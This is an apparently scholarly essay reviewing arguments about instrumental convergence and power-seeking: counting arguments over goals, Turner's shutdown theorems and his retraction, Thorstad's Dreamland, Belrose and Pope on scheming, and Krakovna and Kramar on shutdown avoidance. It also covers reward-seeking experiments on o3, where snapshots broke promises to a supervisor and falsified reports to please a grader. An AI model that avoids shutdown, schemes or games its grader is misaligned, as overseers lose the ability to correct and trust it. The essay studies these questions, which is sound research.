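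The result is the same for two kinds of agent that Gallow distinguishes. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, and four of the five plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent works out what it would choose later and reasons backwards from that, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other four. Between any two particular plans, such as those leading to the first and third prizes, the robot is still equally likely to prefer either one.

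A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk destruction, even though a destroyed agent has no choices. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or it can play a round, which kills it with probability 1/6. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. The safe option leads to no further choices and playing may lead to many, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. If the game has at most two rounds and agents' values for its five possible endings follow Gallow's normal distribution, 64 per cent of agents play the first round. Allowing more rounds raises the figure.

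The example works because staying safe ends the game. In real life, an agent that survives usually goes on making choices, so survival tends to go with having options more than it does here. Still, the bias favours acts that might lead to more choices, and these may not be the acts that make further choices most likely.

Gallow applies similar reasoning to human extinction. People might threaten an agent's survival, and so its future choices, but they also give it decisions it wouldn't face without them. Thorstad uses this point to argue against inferring that an agent that keeps its options open will disempower humanity.

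### Where Gallow and Tarsney differ

Both philosophers conclude that instrumental convergence contains some truth. They find that agents with unknown goals often favour positions with more options, but neither claims that this alone makes catastrophe likely.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about what a forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goals can assume. Tarsney wants predictions that hold for every symmetric goal distribution, so he can't rank some pairs of options. Gallow also assumes independence and symmetry about the mean, so he can assign odds to any two one-off acts, but those odds are always even.

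They also differ over whether two acts can lead to the same outcome. In a grand-world decision, no world could result from both acts, so interiority, permuted interiority and Tarsney's inclusion can never rank one act above the other. Only permuted inclusion, which isn't strictly convergent, can still rank them.

The more agents care about their own acts, the more damaging this is. Suppose a robot adds the value of its drink to a separate value for the room it visits. About three quarters of robots still choose the kitchen if rooms matter only enough to break ties, but the share approaches a half if rooms matter far more than drinks. Gallow has a good case against treating any instrumental goal as certain, but his objection is weaker for agents that care mainly about results. Many discussions of AI risk concern such agents, though it is an assumption that AI agents will have goals like these.

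### Thorstad's Dreamland

Turner and colleagues' theorems about shutdown also depend on how one lists the outcomes. In the corridor example, shutdown was best for about a quarter of reward functions because it was one of four outcomes where a patient robot could settle, along with the room's three spots.

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. A robot in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the robot can settle in 13 places, and entering Dreamland is best for about 77 per cent of reward functions. Dreamland contains a copy of everything the room offers, so the theorem that implied robots tend to avoid shutdown now implies that they tend to enter Dreamland.

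Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues have two possible replies, and that each creates a problem for them. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers could give agents a Dreamland instead of an off switch. Alternatively, they could answer that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but points out that it means giving up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If a large network can be worth about as much to an agent as a single state, we can conclude little from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

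The second reply seems better. If the robot values all ten dream states alike, entering Dreamland is again best for only a quarter of reward functions. A defender of the theorems can add that the outside world contains more real variety than a set of sleep states, and that agents with goals in the outside world will care about that variety. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on what agents care about as well as on the number of states. If the robot also values the three spots in the room alike, the room and Dreamland are equally likely to be best.

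Several readers of Gallow's draft objected to his independence assumption, saying that agents should value similar worlds similarly. This needn't affect the even split between two one-off acts, since desires that link similar worlds can still be as likely as their mirror images. But it can change the results about sequences of choices. If the last four prizes in the waiting game are almost identical, a robot that values them alike waits on the first day with a probability of about 1/2 instead of 4/5.

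### Goals about whole histories

Another reader objected that Gallow had left out what makes resources and technology useful, which is that they give an agent more control later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers that an agent could change slightly at each of a million steps. The agent could improve its technology early on to make each later change larger. The reader expected most agents with random goals to do so.

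Gallow replied that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. He also identified two opposing biases. More plans may begin by gaining power, but those plans may leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that comparing two complete plans is irrelevant, because nearly all the best plans could begin by improving technology even if the agent were equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

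These claims are compatible, as the waiting game shows, but the prediction still depends on what goals are about. Suppose a robot has five moves to push a cart along a corridor. On each move, it can push the cart one metre left or right, or leave it where it is. It can instead spend the first move fitting a motor, which lets it shift the cart three metres either way on each of the other four moves. The result of every plan is certain, and fitting the motor doesn't lead to more plans than any other first move, so neither of Gallow's biases applies.

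| What the robot values | Robots that fit the motor |
|---|---|
| Getting the cart as close as possible to a target within 100 metres either way | about 95% |
| Each final position of the cart, independently | 44% |
| Each sequence of moves, independently | 25% |

In the first row, the target is equally likely to be at any whole-metre mark. Most targets are far away, and the motor gets the cart closer to them. In the second row, the robot's goal is as likely to rate one position high and the next low as to rate both high. The motor lets the cart travel further but stop at only nine positions instead of eleven. In the third row, the robot's goal depends on every step, and fitting the motor is one of four equally good ways to begin. The motor is useful for most goals only if nearby positions are rated similarly and the goals are often out of reach. The reader acknowledged that the result depends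 a little on how one defines the distribution over desires.

When critics questioned his distribution, Gallow replied that it was the most natural one he could find and asked what they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who claims to know nothing about an agent's goals. One answer is to assume something about those goals, as in the first row.

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the reinforcement-learning theorems, has conceded that instrumental convergence may vanish for randomly chosen goals over entire histories. Suppose a robot presses one of four buttons at each of three steps, and each sequence of presses normally produces its own sequence of pictures on a screen. But if the robot starts with the red button, the screen goes blank for good. If the robot cares only about the pictures, starting with red leads to one possible result and starting with blue leads to 16,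 so with a randomly chosen goal it is 16 times as likely to prefer blue. If it also cares about which buttons it presses, both buttons lead to 16 results, because it can keep pressing buttons in front of a blank screen, and it is equally likely to prefer either one. Turner concluded that the best behaviour for randomly chosen goals over entire histories would tend to look like random twitching.

Turner replied that the reward functions people write have much more structure. They usually score what the agent observes at each step and add up the scores, because nobody can grade every possible history of the universe separately. More points are then better, and an agent that finds a way to earn them can often repeat it, so it has a reason to protect itself. He also suggested that if simpler goals are more probable, goals that favour power-seeking might make up most of the total probability.

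That reply is plausible for reward functions that people write, since these tend to be simple. But it restores convergence by assuming that agents' goals have a particular structure. A forecaster who relies on it needs evidence that the agents in question have such goals.

### Promoting a goal and keeping it

How a goal is described also matters to two philosophical objections that don't involve counting. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On a widely held view that Sharadin accepts, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom can then conclude that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources only if acquiring them promotes almost any goal.

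Sharadin considers two philosophical accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal. On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be on some baseline. On the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal if it improves the fit between the world and the goal. Sharadin argues that both accounts weaken the case for dangerous convergence.

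Whether an action promotes a goal can depend on the alternative we compare it with. Taking over the building's electricity supply might make a robot more likely to get coffee than if it stood still in the corridor, but less likely than if it walked straight to the kitchen. This is a problem for informal claims that power "increases the chances" of success. It is less of a problem for Tarsney's theorems, which compare the expected utilities of the available options directly and don't require a separate notion of promotion.

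The second objection concerns goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Suppose a robot can either keep its present tastes and then choose tea or coffee, or accept a software update that will make it choose tea. This choice has the same structure as the one between the kitchen and the pantry. The robot keeps its tastes with probability 3/4 if it cares only about the drink, and 2/3 if it may also care about having its tastes changed.

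In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that dropping a goal is not in itself a failure of means-rationality, because the agent could pursue the goal while it had it and, after dropping it, no longer has that goal to neglect.

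In an online discussion of the paper, they considered an agent that believes some future act would be wrong. Such an agent might have a reason to avoid becoming one that would do it. But they argued that defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on this reason, because the thesis doesn't assume that there are moral facts.

But an agent may not need moral beliefs to have such a reason. In Gallow's example, the robot still has its old desires when it decides whether to accept the update, and it uses them to compare the results. If it wants people to have coffee tomorrow, it has a reason today to refuse an update that would make it serve them tea. An agent that wants only to satisfy whatever desires it has at any given time has no such reason, because accepting the update would be no loss by its own standards.

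## Does counting possible goals tell us anything about trained agents?

Even if forecasters agreed on how to list outcomes and found that most goals over those outcomes favour gaining power, they would not know which goals training tends to produce. In the corridor example, a goal can reward any one of the four places where the robot could settle. Three of these goals lead it into the room, and one leads it to shutdown. To conclude that a particular robot will probably enter the room, a forecaster must also assume that training produces goals in roughly the same proportions as the list.

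Suppose a company's training method is w times as likely to produce the shutdown goal as any one of the other three. The share of its robots that enter the room is then 3/(3 + w). If w is 1, this is 75 per cent, the same share as counting the goals gives. If w is 3, it is 50 per cent, and if w is 27, it is 10 per cent. Training could also make the shutdown goal less likely than each of the others. If w is 1/3, the share is 90 per cent.

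Turner and colleagues came close to stating this premise. They wrote that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, and they thought even well-meaning designers might struggle to write a reward function that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad objected in 2024 that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A theorem that leaves those choices out shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Choosing a good reward function may well be hard, but that claim needs a separate argument.

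### An agent that wants to be switched off

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad supports the objection with an environment from Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can shut down permanently, enter the left room or enter the right room. He imagines an agent that shuts itself down because it values shutdown at 3, two places in the left room at 2 each, two places in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0.

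The theorems compare it with agents that assign the same numbers to different states. If we swap the 3 with a 1 from the right room, the agent goes right. If we swap it with a 2 from the left room, the agent goes left. For a patient agent, shutdown is the single best option in only about 19 per cent of all possible rearrangements.

Thorstad calls facts about rearrangements of an agent's values "motivationally inert", because an agent acts only on the values it has. That is true, but the rearrangements can still matter to a forecaster who doesn't know the agent's values, because they represent other agents that training might have produced. Thorstad also considers this reading, on which the agent is lucky to want shutdown, since a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it other values. He doubts that such small changes could easily have done this.

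Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person with different parents and genes. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, there are 24 ways to assign four values to the four outcomes, and helping comes first in only six of them. With 99 crimes on the list, helping would come first in 1 per cent of the assignments, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit a crime.

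The example shows that a large count can be irrelevant. We know it is irrelevant for people because we have seen how they usually treat old ladies. But nobody has a comparable record for the superintelligent agents Thorstad has in mind, so the example doesn't show whether the count is misleading about them.

### What value learning would have to achieve

Thorstad thinks counting possible goals is misleading because intelligent agents can learn values. He argues that a superintelligent agent would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect.

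Thorstad's evidence comes from language models. He asked GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives. He thinks the standard examples of training going wrong depend on much simpler systems. In one, an agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He observes that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

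These answers show that a model can work out what people would want. Thorstad's conclusion also requires that this knowledge guide what an agent does when it has the means to act otherwise. In his 2024 paper, he distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites evidence that existing systems have moral understanding, but about motivation he says only that those who expect agents to lack it must argue for their view. That is a fair demand of someone predicting catastrophe, but anyone who wants to assign catastrophe a low probability also needs evidence about motivation.

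Rearranging values is also a poor model of how training goes wrong, because training is more likely to get values somewhat wrong than to shuffle them. Thorstad mentions a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Whether errors like this change what an agent does depends on how far apart its values are. Suppose training adds an independent error to each value, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent meant to value shutdown at 3 and some alternative at 2 would then prefer the alternative about 24 per cent of the time. The same errors would practically never lead Thorstad to prefer robbery, because his two values are 101 points apart.

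To test Thorstad's claim, researchers would have to train many agents, measure how far their values depart from the intended ones in unfamiliar situations, and compare these errors with how strongly the intended values weigh against seizing power. He expects the errors to shrink as agents become more capable and train in more varied environments, as he thinks they do in humans. Researchers could test that too, at least on agents weaker than those he discusses.

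### Ngo's objection and Turner's change of mind

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier raised a more basic doubt in an online exchange with Alexander Turner, who claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner that had no goals yet would probably develop such goals if it were trained on a random reward function. An untrained neural network given the same training would probably get stuck in some mediocre pattern of behaviour and never form the concept of a goal. Ngo thought people paid too much attention to the first case, and pointed out that developers control which rewards a system receives as it becomes intelligent.

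Ngo also thought that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. He argued that a human who was optimal for reproductive fitness would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that we can't learn how actual people behave from this. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill in very simple cases. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

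Turner defended idealised models as a first step, much as a physicist might start by treating a cow as a sphere and then add the real differences that matter. He argued that the theorems show most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, and that a reasonably intelligent agent should see this because people can, even though they are far from optimal. Similarly, he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves.

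The second step seems sound for an agent that has goals and plans how to achieve them. Ngo's remaining objection was to the first step. An agent that seeks power after training does so because of the goals it has learned, and these may be very different from the reward functions in the theorems. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. If so, agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing convergent instrumental goals.

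The robot in the corridor shows how the goal an agent learns can differ from its reward function. Suppose its designers reward it for being at the window. It might come to value the window or bright light, or it might just form a habit of turning left at the desk. If the designers reward shutdown instead, a robot that never tries shutting down during training never receives the reward and learns nothing from it. So permuting the rewards doesn't necessarily permute the goals that agents learn.

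Turner came to agree with much of this. In 2022 he argued that trained agents do not, in general, aim for reward, and that in many training methods reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. He wrote that the mistake of treating reward as the agent's aim strongly affected the 2021 paper on optimal policies and, to a lesser degree, his 2022 paper with Tadepalli. He still considered the 2022 paper's results informative about agents that choose based on outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

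He also added a note to the old exchange, writing that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that his own failure to listen had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems could apply more narrowly, to utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses for planning. In 2024 he was harsher. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and he called both papers irrelevant counting arguments.

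The proofs still hold for the agents they describe, but Turner's change of mind affects which real agents those might be. Even on the narrower use, a forecaster has to know that an agent plans with an internal utility function and which such functions training tends to produce. The premise still missing from the argument now concerns learned goals instead of reward functions.

### Networks that should have memorised

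The best evidence that training need not produce the most numerous kind of goal comes from ordinary machine learning. Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) criticises an argument about scheming that Carlsmith had set out in a report. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. According to the argument, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

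Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise beyond their training examples. They give the example of a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the network could give any of 19,999 answers to each. Of all the functions that fit the 992 examples, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the other problems right. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

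Networks can generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent, even though many networks that generalise badly lay close by.

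They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. The principle works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. Elsewhere, the probabilities it assigns depend on how we describe the possibilities, as they did with the remove and boost machines.

This is a strong objection to treating all goals or functions as equally likely. Belrose and Pope go further and suggest a probability of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less that schemers will emerge spontaneously. Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify a figure that low. They also briefly give some direct reasons to doubt that schemers will emerge. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply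 in response to subtle cues. But their estimate would need much more support than this.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose own arguments about deception use counting, agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting functions doesn't work. But he replied that they should have counted the ways to implement each function, and that simple functions can be implemented in far more ways than complex ones.

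For example, suppose a program has 1,000 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes 500 bits, it leaves only 500 for arbitrary answers to other problems, so 2⁵⁰⁰ programs use the table. Programs that add correctly outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. This count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

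So the addition example doesn't refute every counting argument. But neural networks are not random strings of bits, and Hubinger has accepted that nobody understands their parameters well enough to do the corresponding count effectively.

In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant argued that favouring simplicity doesn't help much with goals, because a short specification can leave an agent's goal open, and whatever fills the gap is arbitrary. The participant also distinguished scheming from memorising. More addition problems will expose a network that has only memorised answers, but a capable agent that understands its training will give the right answers whatever its goal is, so more tests of the same kind won't reveal that goal.

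That is a real gap in the analogy, but only for agents that can already plan and deceive. The participant granted that simple game-playing agents can't do this, and that the extra computation deception requires counts against it to some degree.

Another participant asked what counting possible goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60 per cent, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong.

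The same participant described an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to collect coins. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training levels fixed the problem. Countless strange goals would have fitted the new levels equally well, but the agent learned the intended one.

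A defender of counting answered that you can multiply the number of goals by their relative probabilities, and that on any reasonable weighting, most of the total still falls on goals that differ from what people want. The critic replied that this argument would seem to rule out much of what deep learning already does, such as classifying images or following instructions in languages that hardly appear in the instruction training. The defender's method is valid, but its result depends on the relative probabilities, which the two sides disagree about.

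### When a count is evidence

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to explain why the weights can't come from the count itself. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and we draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we specify how to choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

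The post's author concludes that counting possible goals provides some evidence about AI goals, but that this evidence weakens the further the count is from how people train AI systems. A commenter objected that this makes the choice of weights seem more open than it is. The commenter argued that some of the possible settings of an enormous neural network would produce a superintelligent system, but only an extremely small share of those would be friendly. Making a friendly system would therefore likely require adding a great deal of specific information.

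The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. The author thinks we don't know how hard it would be to design a selection process that produces harmless systems as reliably. The commenter's point is reasonable as a description of the starting point of training, but a forecaster needs to know what kind of system training produces.

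Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope describes a case where counting seems useful. Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Carlsmith adds that evidence about Bob's tastes could quickly outweigh the count.

The inference about Bob is sensible, but it relies on more than the number of restaurants. Restaurants need customers, so people in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably eat Chinese food often. Nobody has shown a similar connection between the number of possible goals and how often training produces them.

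Counting goals is easier to defend when training leaves an agent's preferences undetermined. If a robot has spent months being rewarded at the window and has never encountered the shelf or shutdown, its training gives a forecaster little reason to think it values the shelf more than shutdown, or the reverse. Treating those two symmetrically is more reasonable than doing the same for the window and the shelf. But networks may consistently favor some of the preferences that training leaves open. In the original levels, going right and collecting the coin earned the same reward, and the agent learned to go right. To predict that, a forecaster would have needed to know which of the two was easier for the network to learn.

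## What can be predicted once the training process is modelled?

Designers control some of what goes into training, such as which states earn reward, and they can observe the behaviour that comes out. Turner and Tadepalli treat everything in between as a function from numbers to behaviour and ask when changing the numbers would redirect the behaviour. This lets them drop the assumption that agents act optimally. It also lets a forecaster count only the goals that fit what an agent did in training, instead of every conceivable goal.

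### Redirecting a decision procedure

A small version of Pac-Man ends when the player dies, gets a cherry or gets an apple. A decision procedure takes parameters, such as a utility for each ending, and gives the probability of each ending. The procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if some rearrangement of the parameters turns every setting that favours death into one that favours fruit.

A stronger version of the condition requires n different rearrangements that each do this. Every rearranged setting must still be a permitted input, and no two rearrangements may produce the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour fruit as favour death. Suppose the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Two of the six arrangements give death the 10. Swapping death with the cherry turns these into two arrangements that favour fruit, and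 swapping death with the apple gives two more, so four arrangements favour fruit and two favour death. The theorem settles whether having more swaps guarantees a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper on optimal policies left open.

Many procedures meet the condition, including an agent that picks the ending with the highest utility and any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes. So does a simple learning algorithm that mostly repeats the best action it has found, sometimes tries others, and finally settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. An agent that picks an ending at random qualifies trivially, because it is more likely to end up with fruit whatever the parameters are. A procedure that always walks into the ghost does not qualify.

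An agent that picks the ending with the *lowest* utility also qualifies, since a fruit has the lowest number in four of the six arrangements. Having more endings to choose from doesn't help this agent, yet the theorem implies that it tends to survive. So the theorem requires only that more parameter settings produce one kind of behaviour than the other, whether or not power is useful to the agent.

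### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple. The player starts with five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If an agent chooses its first move by the reward attached to each move, at least four times as many reward functions would lead it to choose one of the other four moves as would lead it to climb down.

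But if every move except climbing down were fatal, agents that care about their first move would tend to die, while agents that care about where they end up would tend to climb down and live. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the parameters apply to actions or to outcomes before using the theorem to predict which behaviour is more likely.

Most reward functions that depend only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps lead the agent out of the first room. Far more final screens are possible outside that room than inside it, because there are more rooms to see and more combinations of items and points.

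Real learning algorithms might not find the way out of the first room. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for each item the agent holds at the end. DQN, an early method for training neural networks to play video games, never leaves the first room under any such rewards, so rearranging them can't redirect it. They reason that an algorithm able to explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, would stay in the first room only if the key there had a higher reward than the sword, so swapping the two rewards would make it go for the sword. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, should be even easier to redirect.

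"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. The first claim is persuasive, because a training method that works for many tasks must respond to what designers reward. The second claim counts settings as though designers picked them at random. A designer who wants the agent to stay in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge can choose rewards that keep it there, and a more retargetable algorithm will more reliably produce an agent that stays.

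### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds back some of the designers' influence. It starts from an agent whose behaviour in training was optimal for its designers' reward function. The same behaviour would also have been optimal for many other reward functions, and the paper assumes that the agent learns one of these "training-compatible goals".

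In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting coins. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both training-compatible goals.

The theorem concerns a choice that never came up in training. Suppose someone moves a robot to a building it has never seen, where it can either press a button that is certain to shut it down or do something else. The rewards a goal assigns to the building's states had no effect in training, so rearranging them turns one training-compatible goal into another.

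Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, when the robot arrives there, whereas the robot in the earlier corridor example kept collecting reward in shutdown forever. Suppose the building contains a desk that the robot can reach in one step and never has to leave. With γ at 0.9, staying at the desk counts as 10 discounted visits, and shutting down counts as 1. If the learned goal gives shutdown a reward of 1 and the desk 0.05, shutting down is worth 1 and staying at the desk is worth 0.5, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.05 and staying at the desk is worth 10, so the robot stays at the desk.

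The same swap works for every place the robot can keep returning to, as long as it can make more than one discounted visit there. If the building has n such places, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, and no two goals share a counterpart. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that, excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such places, the fraction is at least nine in ten.

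The true share can be much higher than the theorem guarantees. Suppose there are three such places, each one step away, and all four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of goals, but the true share is 3,999 in 4,000, because shutdown is best only when its reward is more than ten times the highest of the other three.

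### Which assumptions matter

The assumption about discounting is easy to satisfy. With γ at 0.9, a place where the robot can stay permanently counts towards n if it is at most 22 steps away. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which matters because the robot collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose the learned goal penalises every step, as a designer might to make a robot finish quickly, with all rewards between −1 and −0.5. With γ at 0.9, the total discounted reward is at least −1 for shutting down and at most −5 for staying active. Every rearrangement of the rewards then favours shutdown, however many places the building has. If shutdown instead kept producing its reward for ever, the signs of the rewards wouldn't matter, and the swap would still work for places that the robot can reach in one step and never has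 to leave. A forecaster who uses the version with a one-time shutdown reward needs some reason to think that the learned goal makes staying active worthwhile.

Another assumption is that the robot can't get back from the new building to any state it visited in training. The argument also seems to require that the robot could not have entered the building during training. Suppose it spent its training at a window worth 0.5 per step, for a total of 5, and ignored a door to the building. If shutdown is worth 1, the desk 0.05 and everything else in the building nothing, ignoring the door was the right choice. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and the desk, leaving the window for the desk would have been worth 8.6, so ignoring the door was a mistake. The new goal is therefore not training-compatible and isn't counted. Agents that train in a sealed simulation may well meet this condition. It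 is harder to meet for agents that train on live websites, because they could have gone to many places they didn't visit.

Ngo questioned the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. Even if we grant it, Krakovna and Kramar also have to assume that training is equally likely to produce each of the compatible goals. In practice, their argument requires each goal that favours shutdown to be no more likely than any of its n counterparts.

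As in the corridor example, training may instead favour shutdown. If it makes each goal that favours shutdown at most w times as likely as any of its counterparts, then the probability of avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside, is at least n/(n + w). With nine places:

| w | Guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 10% |

So the prediction holds under a moderate bias towards shutdown but not under a large one. Adding places strengthens the guarantee, which is still 99 per cent with 999 places and w at 9. But the number of places depends partly on how finely the forecaster divides up the building, as in the example of the mugs in the pantry. The other assumptions make the swaps available, and the even draw turns the number of swaps into a forecast.

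CoinRun is evidence against an even draw. Levels with the coin in a new position consist of states that the agent never saw in training, so any rewards for those states are training-compatible. If training had drawn evenly from the training-compatible set, the agent would have had unrelated preferences in each new level. Instead, it ran to the right, because the network had picked up a feature that the old and new levels shared. Estimating w therefore requires evidence about what training reinforces. A robot that has learned to accept shutdown in one building may recognise the button in another, which would make w large, but a robot that has learned to get round whatever stops it from finishing a task might treat the button as one more obstacle, which would make w small.

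### Pleasing the grader

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning by having an automated grader score the models' output. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to help users and a model that aims for a high score behave identically. Both goals are training-compatible, like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to measure reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-hacking is different, and means earning high reward in ways the designers didn't intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a program that steers a boat in circles to collect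 points. The program hacks its reward but doesn't seek it, because it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

To change a model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They made two copies of each model. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. A model that follows the grader should use double quotation marks more often in the first copy than in the second. Without these opposing preferences, a model might infer that users like whatever the grader likes.

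They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked the method on each. It usually identified whom the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four kinds of coding test.

They then applied it to four successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

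The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then finds that it can't finish its task without it. The late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if they said the reverse. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The change of belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 later on. A test involving falsified reports showed the same pattern.

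The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and in some settings the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. This counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning has the same effect, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models and their training differ in many ways.

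The o3 result means that training can shift weight from one compatible goal to another and that this shift can be measured, but it doesn't give forecasters the distribution over goals. The size of the gap shows how strongly a belief about the grader affects behaviour on certain tasks, not how likely it is that a model's final goal is reward.

If training produces a robot that seeks reward, the forecast about shutdown also changes. When the robot finds a shutdown button in a new building, it will press the button if it believes its grader rewards doing so, and leave it alone if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task. The number of places where the robot could settle has little effect on this choice. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would still correctly describe the set of goals compatible with training, but this robot's goal would come from a part of that set where their prediction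 that it avoids shutdown can fail.

### Which traits spread

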